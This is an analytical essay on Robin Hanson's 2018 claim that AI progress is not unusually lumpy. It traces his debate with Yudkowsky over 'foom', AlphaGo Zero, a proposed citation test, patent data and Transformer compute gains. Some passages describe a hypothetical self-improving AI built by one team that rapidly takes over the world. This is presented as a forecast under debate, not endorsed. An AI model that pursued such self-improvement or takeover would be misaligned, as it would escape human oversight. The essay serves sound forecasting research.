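# Robin Hanson's 2018 argument that AI progress is not unusually lumpy

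## The foom debate and the dispute over AlphaGo

Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. In March 2018 the economist Robin Hanson argued in a blog post that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is not unusually lumpy, and that recent successes gave little reason to expect one AI team to leap far ahead of the rest of the world. He was continuing a ten-year-old argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about "foom", a very fast rise in one AI system's ability, through self-improvement, until it far exceeds everything else in the world.

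Hanson teaches at George Mason University and earlier spent nine years in AI research. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For some years they both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they debated the matter between June and December 2008. In June 2011 they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In 2013 MIRI collected the posts, a transcript of the live debate and a summary by Kaj Sotala in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

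### The point at issue

Hanson and Yudkowsky had fairly similar views on how large the change would be. Both expected machines to take over most of the world's thinking, and Hanson agreed that the economy could then grow much faster. In one of his models, computers run scanned copies of human brains that do skilled work, and the world economy doubles in a matter of months. He also conceded that a machine vastly smarter than any million people would be a serious problem. He thought this unlikely but was glad that somebody was working on the possibility.

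Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the growth would be local or global. Growth is called global if many teams and firms share in the new ability, and local if one system or team gains most of it. Yudkowsky expected it to be local. He pictured a small research team adding a few deep insights of its own to published work and building, in its basement, a machine good enough to reprogram itself. As Hanson read him, such a machine might start out cheap and unnoticed and be able to take over the world after a weekend. Hanson compared this to Captain Nemo's submarine, a whole technology from one man on an island, and thought there was almost nothing like it in history.

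Lumpiness came into the argument early, as one of the factors that determine how far ahead a winner gets. In November 2008 Hanson listed more than a dozen such factors for firms competing to make the next version of a product. The best firm's lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices ("lumpy design"), and it shrinks if information leaks between rivals or if they build to shared standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. At Jane Street Hanson gave the example of teams that each have thirty insights the others lack. Those insights leak in both directions, so no team gets far ahead overall. If only one insight matters, one team may well be alone in having it for a while. The dispute thus came down to how many insights into thinking in general were still undiscovered and, as Hanson put it in July 2011, how "chunky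 and powerful" they were.

### Ten insights or thousands

After reviewing what cognitive science could and could not yet explain, Yudkowsky estimated that human-level AI required about ten more deep insights, each comparable to Judea Pearl's work on causality. He thought the number was certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He admitted that this was largely intuition, but he gave two arguments that the brain's design is simple. First, by his figures, the human genome has some thirty thousand genes for the entire body, which leaves little room for a thousand separate principles of intelligence. Second, the human and chimpanzee lines separated about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much new machinery. Yet no chimpanzee does science, so a modest change in design had apparently produced an enormous change in ability.

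A machine would also start with advantages that no brain has. Neurons run at about 200 cycles a second and a laptop chip at two billion, and a mind a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. But the case rested mainly on self-improvement. Evolution produced brains and brains produced technology, but the technology never redesigned the brain. An AI that understands its own code could improve its own ability to make improvements.

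Hanson's reply distinguished a system's architecture from its content. In Sotala's summary of his usage, architecture is the system's most important and least modular features, and content is the many small modular ones, the knowledge, routines and detail that accumulate over time. Hanson thought content mattered more. He argued that New York is a great city because of the many people doing particular things there, and that a better street plan in an empty desert would not draw them away. He also cited research on innovation, which finds that most value comes from many small improvements, and that widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Since "intelligence" covers nearly every mental task, he argued, a single insight that improved all of it at once would be a very strange innovation.

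To the point about silicon, Hanson replied that fast chips and editable code are open to every AI team, so they give no one team a lead over the rest. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out a lead from better design. Yudkowsky would need that lead to be large and hard for rivals to copy quickly. Hanson remarked that even twenty successive insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would not be enough to take over the world, though together they would multiply its effectiveness about a million times (2²⁰).

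Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and meant to use its tools to build better tools. Few teams have had such a head start in so general a technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that such tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to tell us much, because the tools could speed up typing but could not improve the brains of the people using them. If a tool improves something by 50%, and that thing accounts for 5% of a team's performance, the team gains only 2.5%, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half of the team's performance, the gain is 25%.

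A second case was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify itself but gradually stopped making progress. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and he then built Cyc, a vast store of hand-coded knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that after fifteen years Cyc did not work even as well as Eurisko. Hanson answered that Cyc might still not have enough knowledge. This answer protects his thesis but makes it hard to test.

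Hanson had stronger evidence from history, where each great transition had spread its gains more widely than the one before. When farming spread into Europe, by the figures he used, the invading farmers supplied only 20 to 50% of the later population, because the locals learned to farm as well. Western Europe started the Industrial Revolution and grew rich from it, but its share of the world's population fell from about 18% in 1500 to about 4% in 2007. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the rise of humans, in which one species took nearly everything. Hanson attributed that outcome to culture, because humans could accumulate knowledge and chimpanzees could neither copy them nor trade with them.

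Hanson accepted that sharp thresholds exist. A computer model of a scanned human brain, for example, is useless until it works, and then it works as well as a person. He allowed that if computing were already cheap when one team got it right, that team could run a great many copies at once and the danger would be real. The audience at Jane Street favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 at the start and Hanson 33 to 32 at the end, when many more people were undecided.

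### AlphaGo and the size of a product

Work on the board game Go by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, prompted further argument. DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and in March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of eighteen international titles. Scientific American reported that AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in May 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the early versions worked. One neural network proposed promising moves, another estimated who would win from a given position, and a search program used both to look ahead. DeepMind first trained the move-proposing network on the games of human experts, then refined it by having it play against itself.

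Yudkowsky soon announced on Facebook that progress in Go had confirmed his predictions. Hanson replied in 2016 by comparing firms with nations. A firm can often make a large advance in one product with a small team working in secret, so progress in single products is fairly lumpy. A nation's abilities grow much more steadily because they combine the work of a great many such teams, and a nation that closed its borders to other people's ideas would do itself great harm. Hanson argued that a Go program is narrow, like a single product, while an AI with near-human competence at almost all the mental tasks in an economy would have a range more like a nation's. He expected a great many teams, sharing a good deal with one another, to build such an AI. He therefore did not consider even a big jump in Go a clear outlier from the usual pattern in software.

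The comparison assumes part of what it is meant to prove. A nation's abilities are an aggregate of those held separately by millions of people, but Yudkowsky had argued at Jane Street that intelligence is less like a city than like a car, one machine with one design. Those who expect foom must believe that some AI software departs from the ordinary pattern of innovation, in which scope, cost, value, team size and sharing are related in familiar ways. Hanson said they could change his mind by assembling a formal dataset of software projects and innovations, and finding in it a group of AI programs with markedly more generality and lumpier gains. One could then estimate the chance that a single small team would end up with a large part of the world's AI ability. He put that chance above zero, but thought that foom had received too much attention for its importance.

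### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's next program used no human games at all. To reach superhuman performance in the hardest domains without human input was, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, a long-standing ambition of AI research. The new program had a single neural network. For any position, this network gives a probability for each possible move (together written *p*) and a forecast *v* of the winner. Before every move a search runs 1,600 simulations under the network's guidance, and it usually arrives at better move probabilities, π, than the network had offered. The program plays a game against itself in this way and records the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to reduce the quantity

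*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third, weighted by a constant *c*, keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which then supplies new targets for the network.

AlphaGo Zero began training from random play. Within 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After about three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0, using four of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for about 40 days. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

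Later that October, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted the result as evidence for his side. His first point was about content, the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries and taught to children from an early age. As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge of this sort was the barrier to rapid gains in AI. DeepMind discarded all of it, and the program played better.

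The ratings that Silver and colleagues published complicate the lesson slightly. On their scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master had essentially the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but still used human games and hand-made features. So 1,119 of the 1,446 points between the first program and the last were gained while the programs still drew on human knowledge, and only 327 were gained in the step to the program that did without it. This split is rough, since the programs differed in other ways too. In a separate experiment, using a newer type of network, the residual network, added over 600 points, and merging the two old networks into one added about 600 more. These results are good evidence that architecture matters a great deal in Go, which was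 Yudkowsky's main contention, but weaker evidence for his harsher claim that our accumulated skills are "crap".

Yudkowsky also argued that if Hanson were right, adapting AI to a new field should take many components from many companies, and no one laboratory should pull far ahead of the rest. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. If nobody else could build it, Yudkowsky wrote, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas such as residual networks. The second explanation partly supports Hanson, because it means part of AlphaGo Zero's design was already public.

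Yudkowsky also pointed to the speed of progress in computer Go. In two years, programs had gone from not coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that their makers hardly bothered with human opponents. People had produced something that looked like foom just by improving and simplifying the architecture, without any AI rewriting itself. Yudkowsky had based most of his 2008 case on self-improvement, but he now thought the debate could begin to settle before self-improvement started. He added that he had not foreseen AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". In his view, reality was further from Hanson's position than his own forecasts had been.

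Yudkowsky did not claim that AlphaGo was a general AI, and he granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can make its own training data. Hanson's defenders might reply that the wider world is full of facts that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly. If so, Yudkowsky wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it, since a great deal would depend on it.

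Hanson replied that the issue was how fast one system could grow relative to the rest of the world, over a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. Rapid progress in narrow fields had long been common in AI, but average progress across all fields had been slow, and he estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. Computer scientists had long been finding simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting programs and linear regression, which is itself built on the more general tool of matrix inversion. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He thought its makers deserved praise and that more such tools would surely follow, but he doubted that it was the last one needed or anywhere near the last.

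Hanson also restated his view that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool but matters much less than the mass of detail in a complex system. Most real problems, he argued, require combinations of tools so complicated that the main difficulty is managing the complexity. On this view, even a team that discovered the last simple tool would not foom, because simple tools would never be enough by themselves. He rejected what he described as the opposite view, that with enough good tools and some data, a few fairly obvious combinations will handle almost any job in the economy. In that case, whoever found the last tool might gain an enormous lead, provided the tool was powerful enough. He allowed that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

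Hanson's reply is fair as a point about breadth, but if every success of this kind is merely one more tool, no victory in a single game can ever count as evidence against his view. He looked for evidence elsewhere, in how complex our strongest and broadest systems turn out to be. The human brain is arguably one such system, and he suggested that until broad artificial ones exist, researchers could study how complexity varies among the most capable systems we already have.

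## Hanson's argument of March 2018 and the test he proposed

In early 2018, Yudkowsky complained on the writer Sam Harris's podcast that Hanson's view was hard to test, and asked what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson answered in March with a post on Overcoming Bias, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, that restated his case and named two kinds of evidence that would count against it. The argument has six steps.

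1. Hanson still expected rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but global change and not local.
2. Much work on AI risk aims at an AI whose values won't drift over time. If one AI dominates, this might prevent drift everywhere. If many AIs have similar abilities, it would also take strong global governance, which Hanson thought a tall order any time soon. He inferred that people who concentrate on drift in a single system expect a single system to dominate.
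3. The main reason he knew of to expect this is that AI progress may be unusually lumpy. A team that found one big lump might then jump far ahead of the others.
4. Hanson appealed again to the research on innovation, and thought that computer science and AI had so far followed the same pattern of mostly small advances. He allowed exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.
5. One large advance is weak evidence that large advances are common. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as a sign of lumpiness, but one big earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate of how earthquakes vary in size.
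6. Two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. So would unusually unequal citations among recent papers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

The inference about what other people expect is weak. Someone who expects many AIs might still study drift in a single system, because each AI would need the same protection. The claim that lumpy progress is the main route to one dominant system matters more to the argument. Hanson discussed another route in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a February 2019 post about a report by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large collection of narrow services, often supplied by separate firms. His critics replied that one broad system might do the same tasks more efficiently. If so, a single system could dominate even if every improvement to it had been small. Drawing on the economics of firms, Hanson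 answered that smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless there are special reasons to be big, such as work that needs close coordination. That may be right, but it is a separate argument that citation data cannot test.

Hanson supported his claim that most advances are small with another example in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Records of the best locomotive of each period go back to about 1800, and although the graph is not quite smooth, its biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. A reader of his 2016 post on Overcoming Bias had supplied an example from AI, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Arimaa. It had gained about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. Most of the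 changes were small, but by these figures the largest two supplied about 40% of the gain.

### One large advance or two

The comparison with earthquakes holds only if our existing estimate already allows for events of that size. A single earthquake larger than anyone had thought possible would change the estimate a lot. Hanson seems to have had this in mind in 2019, when he called AlphaGo "a lump". He agreed that it didn't fit a picture in which all teams progress equally at all times, but thought it was consistent with the lumpiness of the previous seventy years of computing.

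An illustration shows why two advances in a row would count for more. Suppose that a huge advance has a 10% chance of arriving in any one year if AI is an ordinary field, and a 30% chance if AI is unusually lumpy. Over 20 years the probabilities are:

| Observation | AI is ordinary | AI is lumpy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one huge advance | 88% | 99.9% | 1.1 |
| Huge advances in two successive years at some point | 16% | 77% | 4.8 |

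The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first, and it measures how strongly the observation favors lumpy AI. Someone who initially gave lumpy AI a 50% probability would move to only 53% on learning that there had been at least one huge advance, but to 83% on learning that there had been two in successive years. Years without a huge advance are also evidence. Exactly one huge advance in the 20 years has a probability of 27% if AI is ordinary and 0.7% if it is lumpy, so that outcome would favor Hanson's view by about 40 to 1.

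These figures treat the years as independent, but one advance often leads to another. If a huge advance raised the chance of another the next year from 10% to 30%, even in an ordinary field, the probability of a successive pair would be 42%, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 4.8 to 1.8. AlphaGo Zero appeared the calendar year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but DeepMind developed it from AlphaGo, so it would be hard to count the two as independent.

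The illustration also leaves out how general an advance is. A leap in one board game counts the same as a leap in most of the work people do, although only the second could give one system a lead over the whole world. Hanson wrote in 2016 that innovations differ in lumpiness partly because they differ in generality. Very general advances may be so rare that twenty years of history, or even seventy, contain too few to estimate their rate.

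### The citation test

Citations offered a much larger sample. Hanson reasoned that bigger advances gain more citations, so a few papers should take a larger share of the total in a field with lumpier progress. As a standard of comparison, he used *Science of science* (2018), a review by Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues that had just appeared in the journal Science. They take the papers that a field published in one year and divide each paper's citations by the average for that group. For most fields, the results lie on the same curve, which is close to a lognormal distribution, in which most papers get few citations, a few get very many, and the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve.

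The width of this bell curve, σ, determines how unequally citations are distributed. Golosovsky (2020), in *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, reports that nearly all earlier studies of journals, fields and institutions found a σ between 1 and 1.2. On a lognormal curve with σ = 1.1, the top 1% of papers get about 11% of all citations. If machine learning had a σ of 1.5, its top 1% would get about 20%. Hanson proposed looking for a difference of this kind. He thought there would be enough papers to detect lumpiness even if it was confined to machine learning and to the last five years.

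Hanson did not run the test, but he wrote in the post that he expected recent citations in machine learning would not be much lumpier than those of most fields through history.

A comparison between fields can show whether AI is unusually lumpy, but not whether the usual amount of lumpiness is enough for foom. *Lumpiness*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, points out that the word has no agreed threshold and asks whether foom might be possible even if AI is only as lumpy as everything else. Hanson told AI Impacts that citations are "not that lumpy", since the few most cited papers get a fairly small share of the total. This is a fair description of the top 1% of papers, but on the same curve the top 10% get about 43% of citations.

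Hanson added two notes to the post within the month. On March 24 he considered the possibility that citations might reflect only an advance's rank within its field, and not its size. In that case, the best paper in a field whose five advances have sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would get as many citations as the best paper in a field with sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500, and the two fields would look equally lumpy. Hanson thought this would be surprising and therefore unlikely, and he wanted clear evidence that fields differ greatly in lumpiness before he took it seriously. On March 27 he suggested that data on the value and citations of patents might be more directly relevant, and asked whether these were more unequal in computer science, AI and machine learning than elsewhere.

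### Objections from readers

Readers of Overcoming Bias raised several objections in the comments, one of which was that important work may be secret. A commenter argued that universities contribute almost nothing to progress in software, and that a company with something big has every reason to hide it from competitors. Another gave algorithmic trading as a branch of computing where the best work stays private. If the largest lumps are trade secrets, citations will miss them. Hanson replied that people who call recent progress in machine learning lumpy have been pointing to published results, so there are enough of these for his test. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in print. It is a weaker answer to the worry about future progress, because a team about to pull far ahead might well stop publishing first.

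Two other comments concerned self-improvement. According to one, AI may have a threshold beyond which it improves itself explosively, so ordinary citations up to now would imply only that no system has reached it. A reply, possibly Hanson's, was that anyone who cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence of a new lumpiness is claiming that AI has already passed some relevant threshold. This reply challenges Yudkowsky's use of the example but does not address whether a threshold for explosive self-improvement exists.

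The other commenter expected some small lump to snowball into the largest lump ever, and asked how many self-reinforcing improvements we would have to see before believing that one could grow without limit. Suppose that each improvement makes possible another *k* times its size. If *k* is below 1, the whole chain adds up to 1/(1 − *k*) times the first improvement, or 2 times for *k* = 0.5 and 10 times for *k* = 0.9. At *k* = 1 the sum has no limit. A long record of weak amplification could therefore precede a very sudden change. Someone in the thread, again perhaps Hanson, replied that an advance which allows more self-improvement is simply a larger lump, and that the dispute is about whether such unusually large lumps exist. This definition is reasonable, but it makes the size of a lump depend on what follows from it, which the citations of the past five years can't measure.

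One reader used the first atomic bomb to raise a different objection. Many small improvements went into the bomb, the reader wrote, and each alone left the maximum yield of a nuclear device at zero, but together they raised it to 22 kilotons. Hanson had listed nuclear weapons among his exceptions, as a case where one big innovation held much of the value. The reader argued that ability can jump suddenly without any big innovation. The notes on Rice's wiki generalize this to an AI that might need many small insights, most of which do little for it until the last one is in place. Citation counts would then show only modest papers right up to the jump. The comment seems to have drawn no reply, and it is probably the most damaging objection to the test. It is less damaging to Hanson's broader view, because if the small steps are public, rival teams should be near the same threshold and may soon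 follow the first team across it.

### Whether citations can show lumpiness

In the 2019 interview Hanson said that the lumpiness of citations seems to be the same in every field and at every time. Even mathematics, which people like to picture as a few powerful results, has the same distribution. He presented this as evidence that research in general isn't very lumpy. But it may equally mean that citations don't measure lumpiness. If citations have the same distribution however large a field's advances are, then finding the usual distribution in machine learning has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence about how lumpy machine learning is. Hanson came close to granting this when he said that lumpiness may vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" that citations don't capture.

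There are reasons to think that something other than the size of advances produces the curve. Néda, Varga and Biró (2017), in *Science and Facebook*, compared the citations of more than 600,000 papers with the "shares" of more than 150,000 posts on 16 Facebook pages, among them those of CNN, NASA and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. After division by the average, both sets fell on the same curve. Their explanation ignores differences in quality altogether. An item that already has *x* citations or shares gains more at a rate *s*(*x* + *b*), where *s* and *b* are constants, so the rich get richer. Meanwhile the number of items grows exponentially at a rate γ. If *x* now stands for an item's count divided by the average, the model gives the distribution

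*f*(*x*) = [*g*/(*g* − 1)] · [1 + *x*/(*g* − 1)]^(−1−*g*), with *g* = γ/*s*,

and *g* = 1.4 fits both science and Facebook well. This doesn't prove that quality is irrelevant to citations, since different processes can produce the same curve. It does mean that the shape alone is poor evidence about how large a field's advances are. In this model a field could also become more or less unequal merely because it began to grow at a different speed.

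Golosovsky gives quality a larger role. In his model, a paper's "fitness", its appeal to other researchers, determines how many of them find and cite it directly. Others then copy the reference from those papers, and the copying can spread from paper to paper. He fitted the model to 40,195 papers in physics, 6,313 in mathematics and 3,043 in economics, all from 1984, and found nearly the same spread of fitness in each field. A supporter of Hanson could take this to mean that the three fields really are equally lumpy. Golosovsky himself suggests that research teams and institutions probably have the same kind of hierarchy everywhere. One of Hanson's commenters made a similar guess in 2018, that the curve is so constant because nearly all citations come from academia.

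Fields do not match perfectly, so the test keeps some value. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, found that many fields have fairly similar distributions but that there are "quite some exceptions". According to Golosovsky, however, these exceptions occur especially in fields where the average paper gets few citations, so they may reflect citing habits. He also found that fields match well about six years after publication and diverge later, mainly among the most highly cited papers, because copying works differently from field to field. A test on the last five years of machine learning would therefore use papers still at the age when fields' distributions look alike. If one waited longer, a difference among the most highly cited papers could be due to copying.

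Patent citations may have the same problem. Golosovsky notes that in the United States they follow a lognormal curve with σ = 1.1, the same width as for scientific papers. The monetary value of patents is a more promising measure because it doesn't depend on how people cite.

A clearly abnormal result for machine learning would still have counted against Hanson's argument, but the normal result he expected could do little to support it. In 2019 he described more direct evidence that might change his mind. One kind was a measure of the importance of each AI advance over time. The other was experiments in which researchers build systems with different architectures and different amounts of detailed work put into them. He said that an architecture that improves performance by 10% is worth having but makes little difference to when or how suddenly powerful AI arrives, whereas one that improves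 it by a factor of 100 could suddenly put one team that far ahead of everyone else.

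## Whether AI advances come in unusually large pieces

Hanson's citation test depends on a regularity found in many sciences. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, compared papers from 14 fields, most of them published in 1999. A paper with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But when each paper's citation count was divided by the average for its field, a single lognormal curve with σ² = 1.3 fitted all the fields. Fitting each field separately gave values of σ² between 1.0 and 1.8. Cybernetics, the only branch of computer science included, had a σ² of 1.3, though this was based on just 704 papers.

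Waltman and colleagues checked this on 184 fields and about 750,000 papers. If every field had the same curve, about 10% of the papers in each should belong to the top 10% overall. The actual share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Much of the discrepancy came from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. Without them, 23 of 176 fields fell outside that range, compared with 14 expected by chance.

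The remaining differences seem to be real, since fields that were unusual in 1994 also tended to be unusual in 1999. Waltman and colleagues suggest that some fields may simply have a few very influential papers and many minor ones. If so, citations respond somewhat to lumpiness, and Hanson's test is more useful than it would be if every field had the same curve. Fields differed far more when Waltman and colleagues counted only three years of citations, but only slightly more with five years than with ten. A fair test of machine learning should therefore give each year's papers about five years to collect citations.

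### How unequal ordinary research is

On a lognormal curve, the top fraction *p* of papers holds a share of all citations equal to

Φ(σ − *z*), with *z* = Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*),

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The reason is that weighting each paper by its citations moves the bell curve of logarithms up by σ standard deviations and leaves its width alone. A paper that stands *z* standard deviations above the middle of the original curve is only *z* − σ above the middle of the new one.

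With σ² = 1.3 (σ ≈ 1.14), the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of citations, the top 10% receive about 44%, and the bottom half receive 13%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers have the same number of citations and 1 if one paper has them all, is 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1, or about 0.58.

Hanson had written on Overcoming Bias that "most of the value in innovation is found in many small innovations". If citations measure value and a small innovation is a paper with fewer citations than average, the curve is inconsistent with this claim, because such papers make up 72% of the total but receive only 28% of the citations. But even the most cited paper in a field of 10,000 would typically have only about 0.5% of all citations. This figure is more relevant to foom, because a team would need a single enormous advance, not just one in the top tenth, to jump far ahead of the world.

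Financial returns are more unequally distributed than citations. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight datasets on inventions from firms and universities and found that the top 10% produced between 48% and 93% of the returns. They also found that returns from even a very large portfolio of projects are unpredictable, because so much depends on a few successes. This slightly weakens Hanson's comparison between firms and nations. A nation's progress is smoother than a firm's, but combining many projects removes less of the lumpiness than one might expect.

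Hanson had also suggested comparing the value of patents across fields. The best evidence comes from renewals. Owners must pay rising fees to keep a patent in force, so the time they stop paying indicates roughly what it was worth to them. Schankerman (1998), in *How valuable is patent protection*, applied this method to French patents and found that their value was highly skewed, in a pattern that varied between fields. Vigil and Zhang (2022), in *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements*, converted these results into shares of value. They also made similar calculations for American patents, using changes in the owner's stock price when a patent was granted and citations from later patents.

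| Technology | Top 10%'s share of value, from renewals | Top 10%'s share of value, from stock prices | Top 10%'s share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 55% | 57% | 45% |
| Chemicals | 61% | 60% | 45% |
| Mechanical | 76% | 52% | 35% |
| Electronics | 80–86% | 60% | 42% |

Electronics is the closest of these to computing. The value of its patents looks far more unequal than that of pharmaceutical patents in the French renewal data, but hardly more so in the stock-price data. Vigil and Zhang also review a renewal study of European patents from the early 1980s, in which the top 10% of patents hold about 86% of the value in electronics and 85% in pharmaceuticals. So these studies don't consistently show that electronics patents are more unequal, and none of the figures separates out software or AI. Srinivasan (2024) reports that AI patents are worth 9% more than comparable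 patents and attract 26% more citations, but these are averages and don't show whether a few patents hold most of the value.

The table also casts doubt on the citation test, because mechanical and electronic patents have the most unequal values when judged by renewals but the least unequal citations. The comparison is rough, since the columns cover different countries and periods, and the renewal shares depend on a lognormal curve that Vigil and Zhang fitted to two points near the top of the distribution. Stock prices probably understate the inequality, because they reflect what investors expected before anyone knew which patents would succeed. Still, patent citations seem to be a poor guide to which technologies have the most concentrated value.

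For electronics, the lowest renewal figure implies a σ of about 2.1. On that curve, the top 1% of patents hold about 42% of the value, and the best of 10,000 holds 5 or 6%, roughly ten times its share on the citation curve. Ordinary innovation may be much lumpier than Hanson's phrase suggests. In his defense, patent data omit the many small improvements that nobody patents, and Schankerman found that patent protection is not the main source of private returns to research.

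### Citations in computer science since 2017

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, came close to running Hanson's test. They collected 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025 and calculated how unequally each year's citations were spread. The Gini coefficient stayed near 0.60 until 2017, the year Google researchers published the Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. It then climbed to a peak of 0.69 before easing slightly. If citations were lognormally distributed at both levels, the top 1% of papers would have gone from about 13% of citations to about 19%, a large change in the direction Hanson did not expect. The flat period before 2017 is short, though, because the citation data are incomplete before 2012.

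This test differs slightly from Hanson's because Lu and colleagues used the citations made in one year to papers of any age, while his uses the citations to papers published in one year. Their figure can rise because researchers keep citing a few classics, even if citations to new papers are no more unequal than before. It also leaves out papers that nobody cited that year, so its level doesn't measure inequality across the whole literature.

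Another problem is that the figure covers all of computer science, in which AI's share of papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. If AI papers began to get more citations than the rest of computer science, the overall figure could rise without any change in how lumpy AI is. For example, if two equally large fields each have the ordinary Gini coefficient of 0.58, but the average paper in one gets three times as many citations as in the other, the combined Gini coefficient is about 0.63.

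Lu and colleagues interpret the rise as a narrowing of attention. Papers' keywords also became more concentrated after 2017, and 54% of some 919,000 moves by researchers between AI, systems and theory ended in AI. Newcomers to a crowded field may all cite the same famous papers. A large advance would also attract newcomers, so this reading doesn't rule out lumpiness. But it means that the citations partly measure how crowded the field is.

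It would help to know whether other fast-growing fields show the same rise. Lu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Johan Chu and James Evans, which found that attention in growing fields concentrates on an increasingly fixed canon. Some of the increase in computer science may therefore be a normal effect of growth. Lu and colleagues looked for a parallel in structural biology after the arrival of cryo-electron microscopy and of DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold. They found the same cycle of new ideas appearing and then drying up, but this comparison did not cover the inequality of citations. I think the rise since 2017 is mild evidence that AI progress is lumpy.

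### How much the Transformer contributed

A more direct approach is to measure what each idea adds to performance. Hanson told AI Impacts that in his years as an AI researcher he had read many papers with box diagrams of system architectures, and had come to think that the good systems were good mostly because people had done a lot of work on them. By the criterion he gave in that interview, a 10% gain from better architecture would matter little, but a gain of 10 or 100 times would matter a great deal.

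Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, have since produced numbers of this kind for language models. They use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less computation a new method needs to match an old method's result. Anson Ho and others had earlier estimated a total 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which innovations it came from.

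They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a working model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes they tested, such as better ways of adjusting the network during training, each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 on small models. Including published estimates for three changes they did not test (better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that use only some of their parts at a time) would raise this factor to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

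Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Each one helped on its own, unlike the small steps behind the first atomic bomb, which achieved nothing until they were combined. However, they all belong to systems that already worked, and such experiments would not reveal a threshold that nobody has reached.

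To explain the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes. They compared the Transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older architecture that reads text in order and carries a summary forward. A Transformer instead relates the words of a passage directly to one another. For both, the error *L* in predicting text fell with compute *C* according to

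*L* − 1.9 = *A* · *C*^(−α),

where *A* is a constant and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match an LSTM trained with compute *C*, a Transformer therefore needs an amount proportional to *C*^(0.067/0.093), or *C*^0.72. Its advantage grows as *C*^0.28 and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 times for the budgets of 2017 and 352 times for those of 2023.

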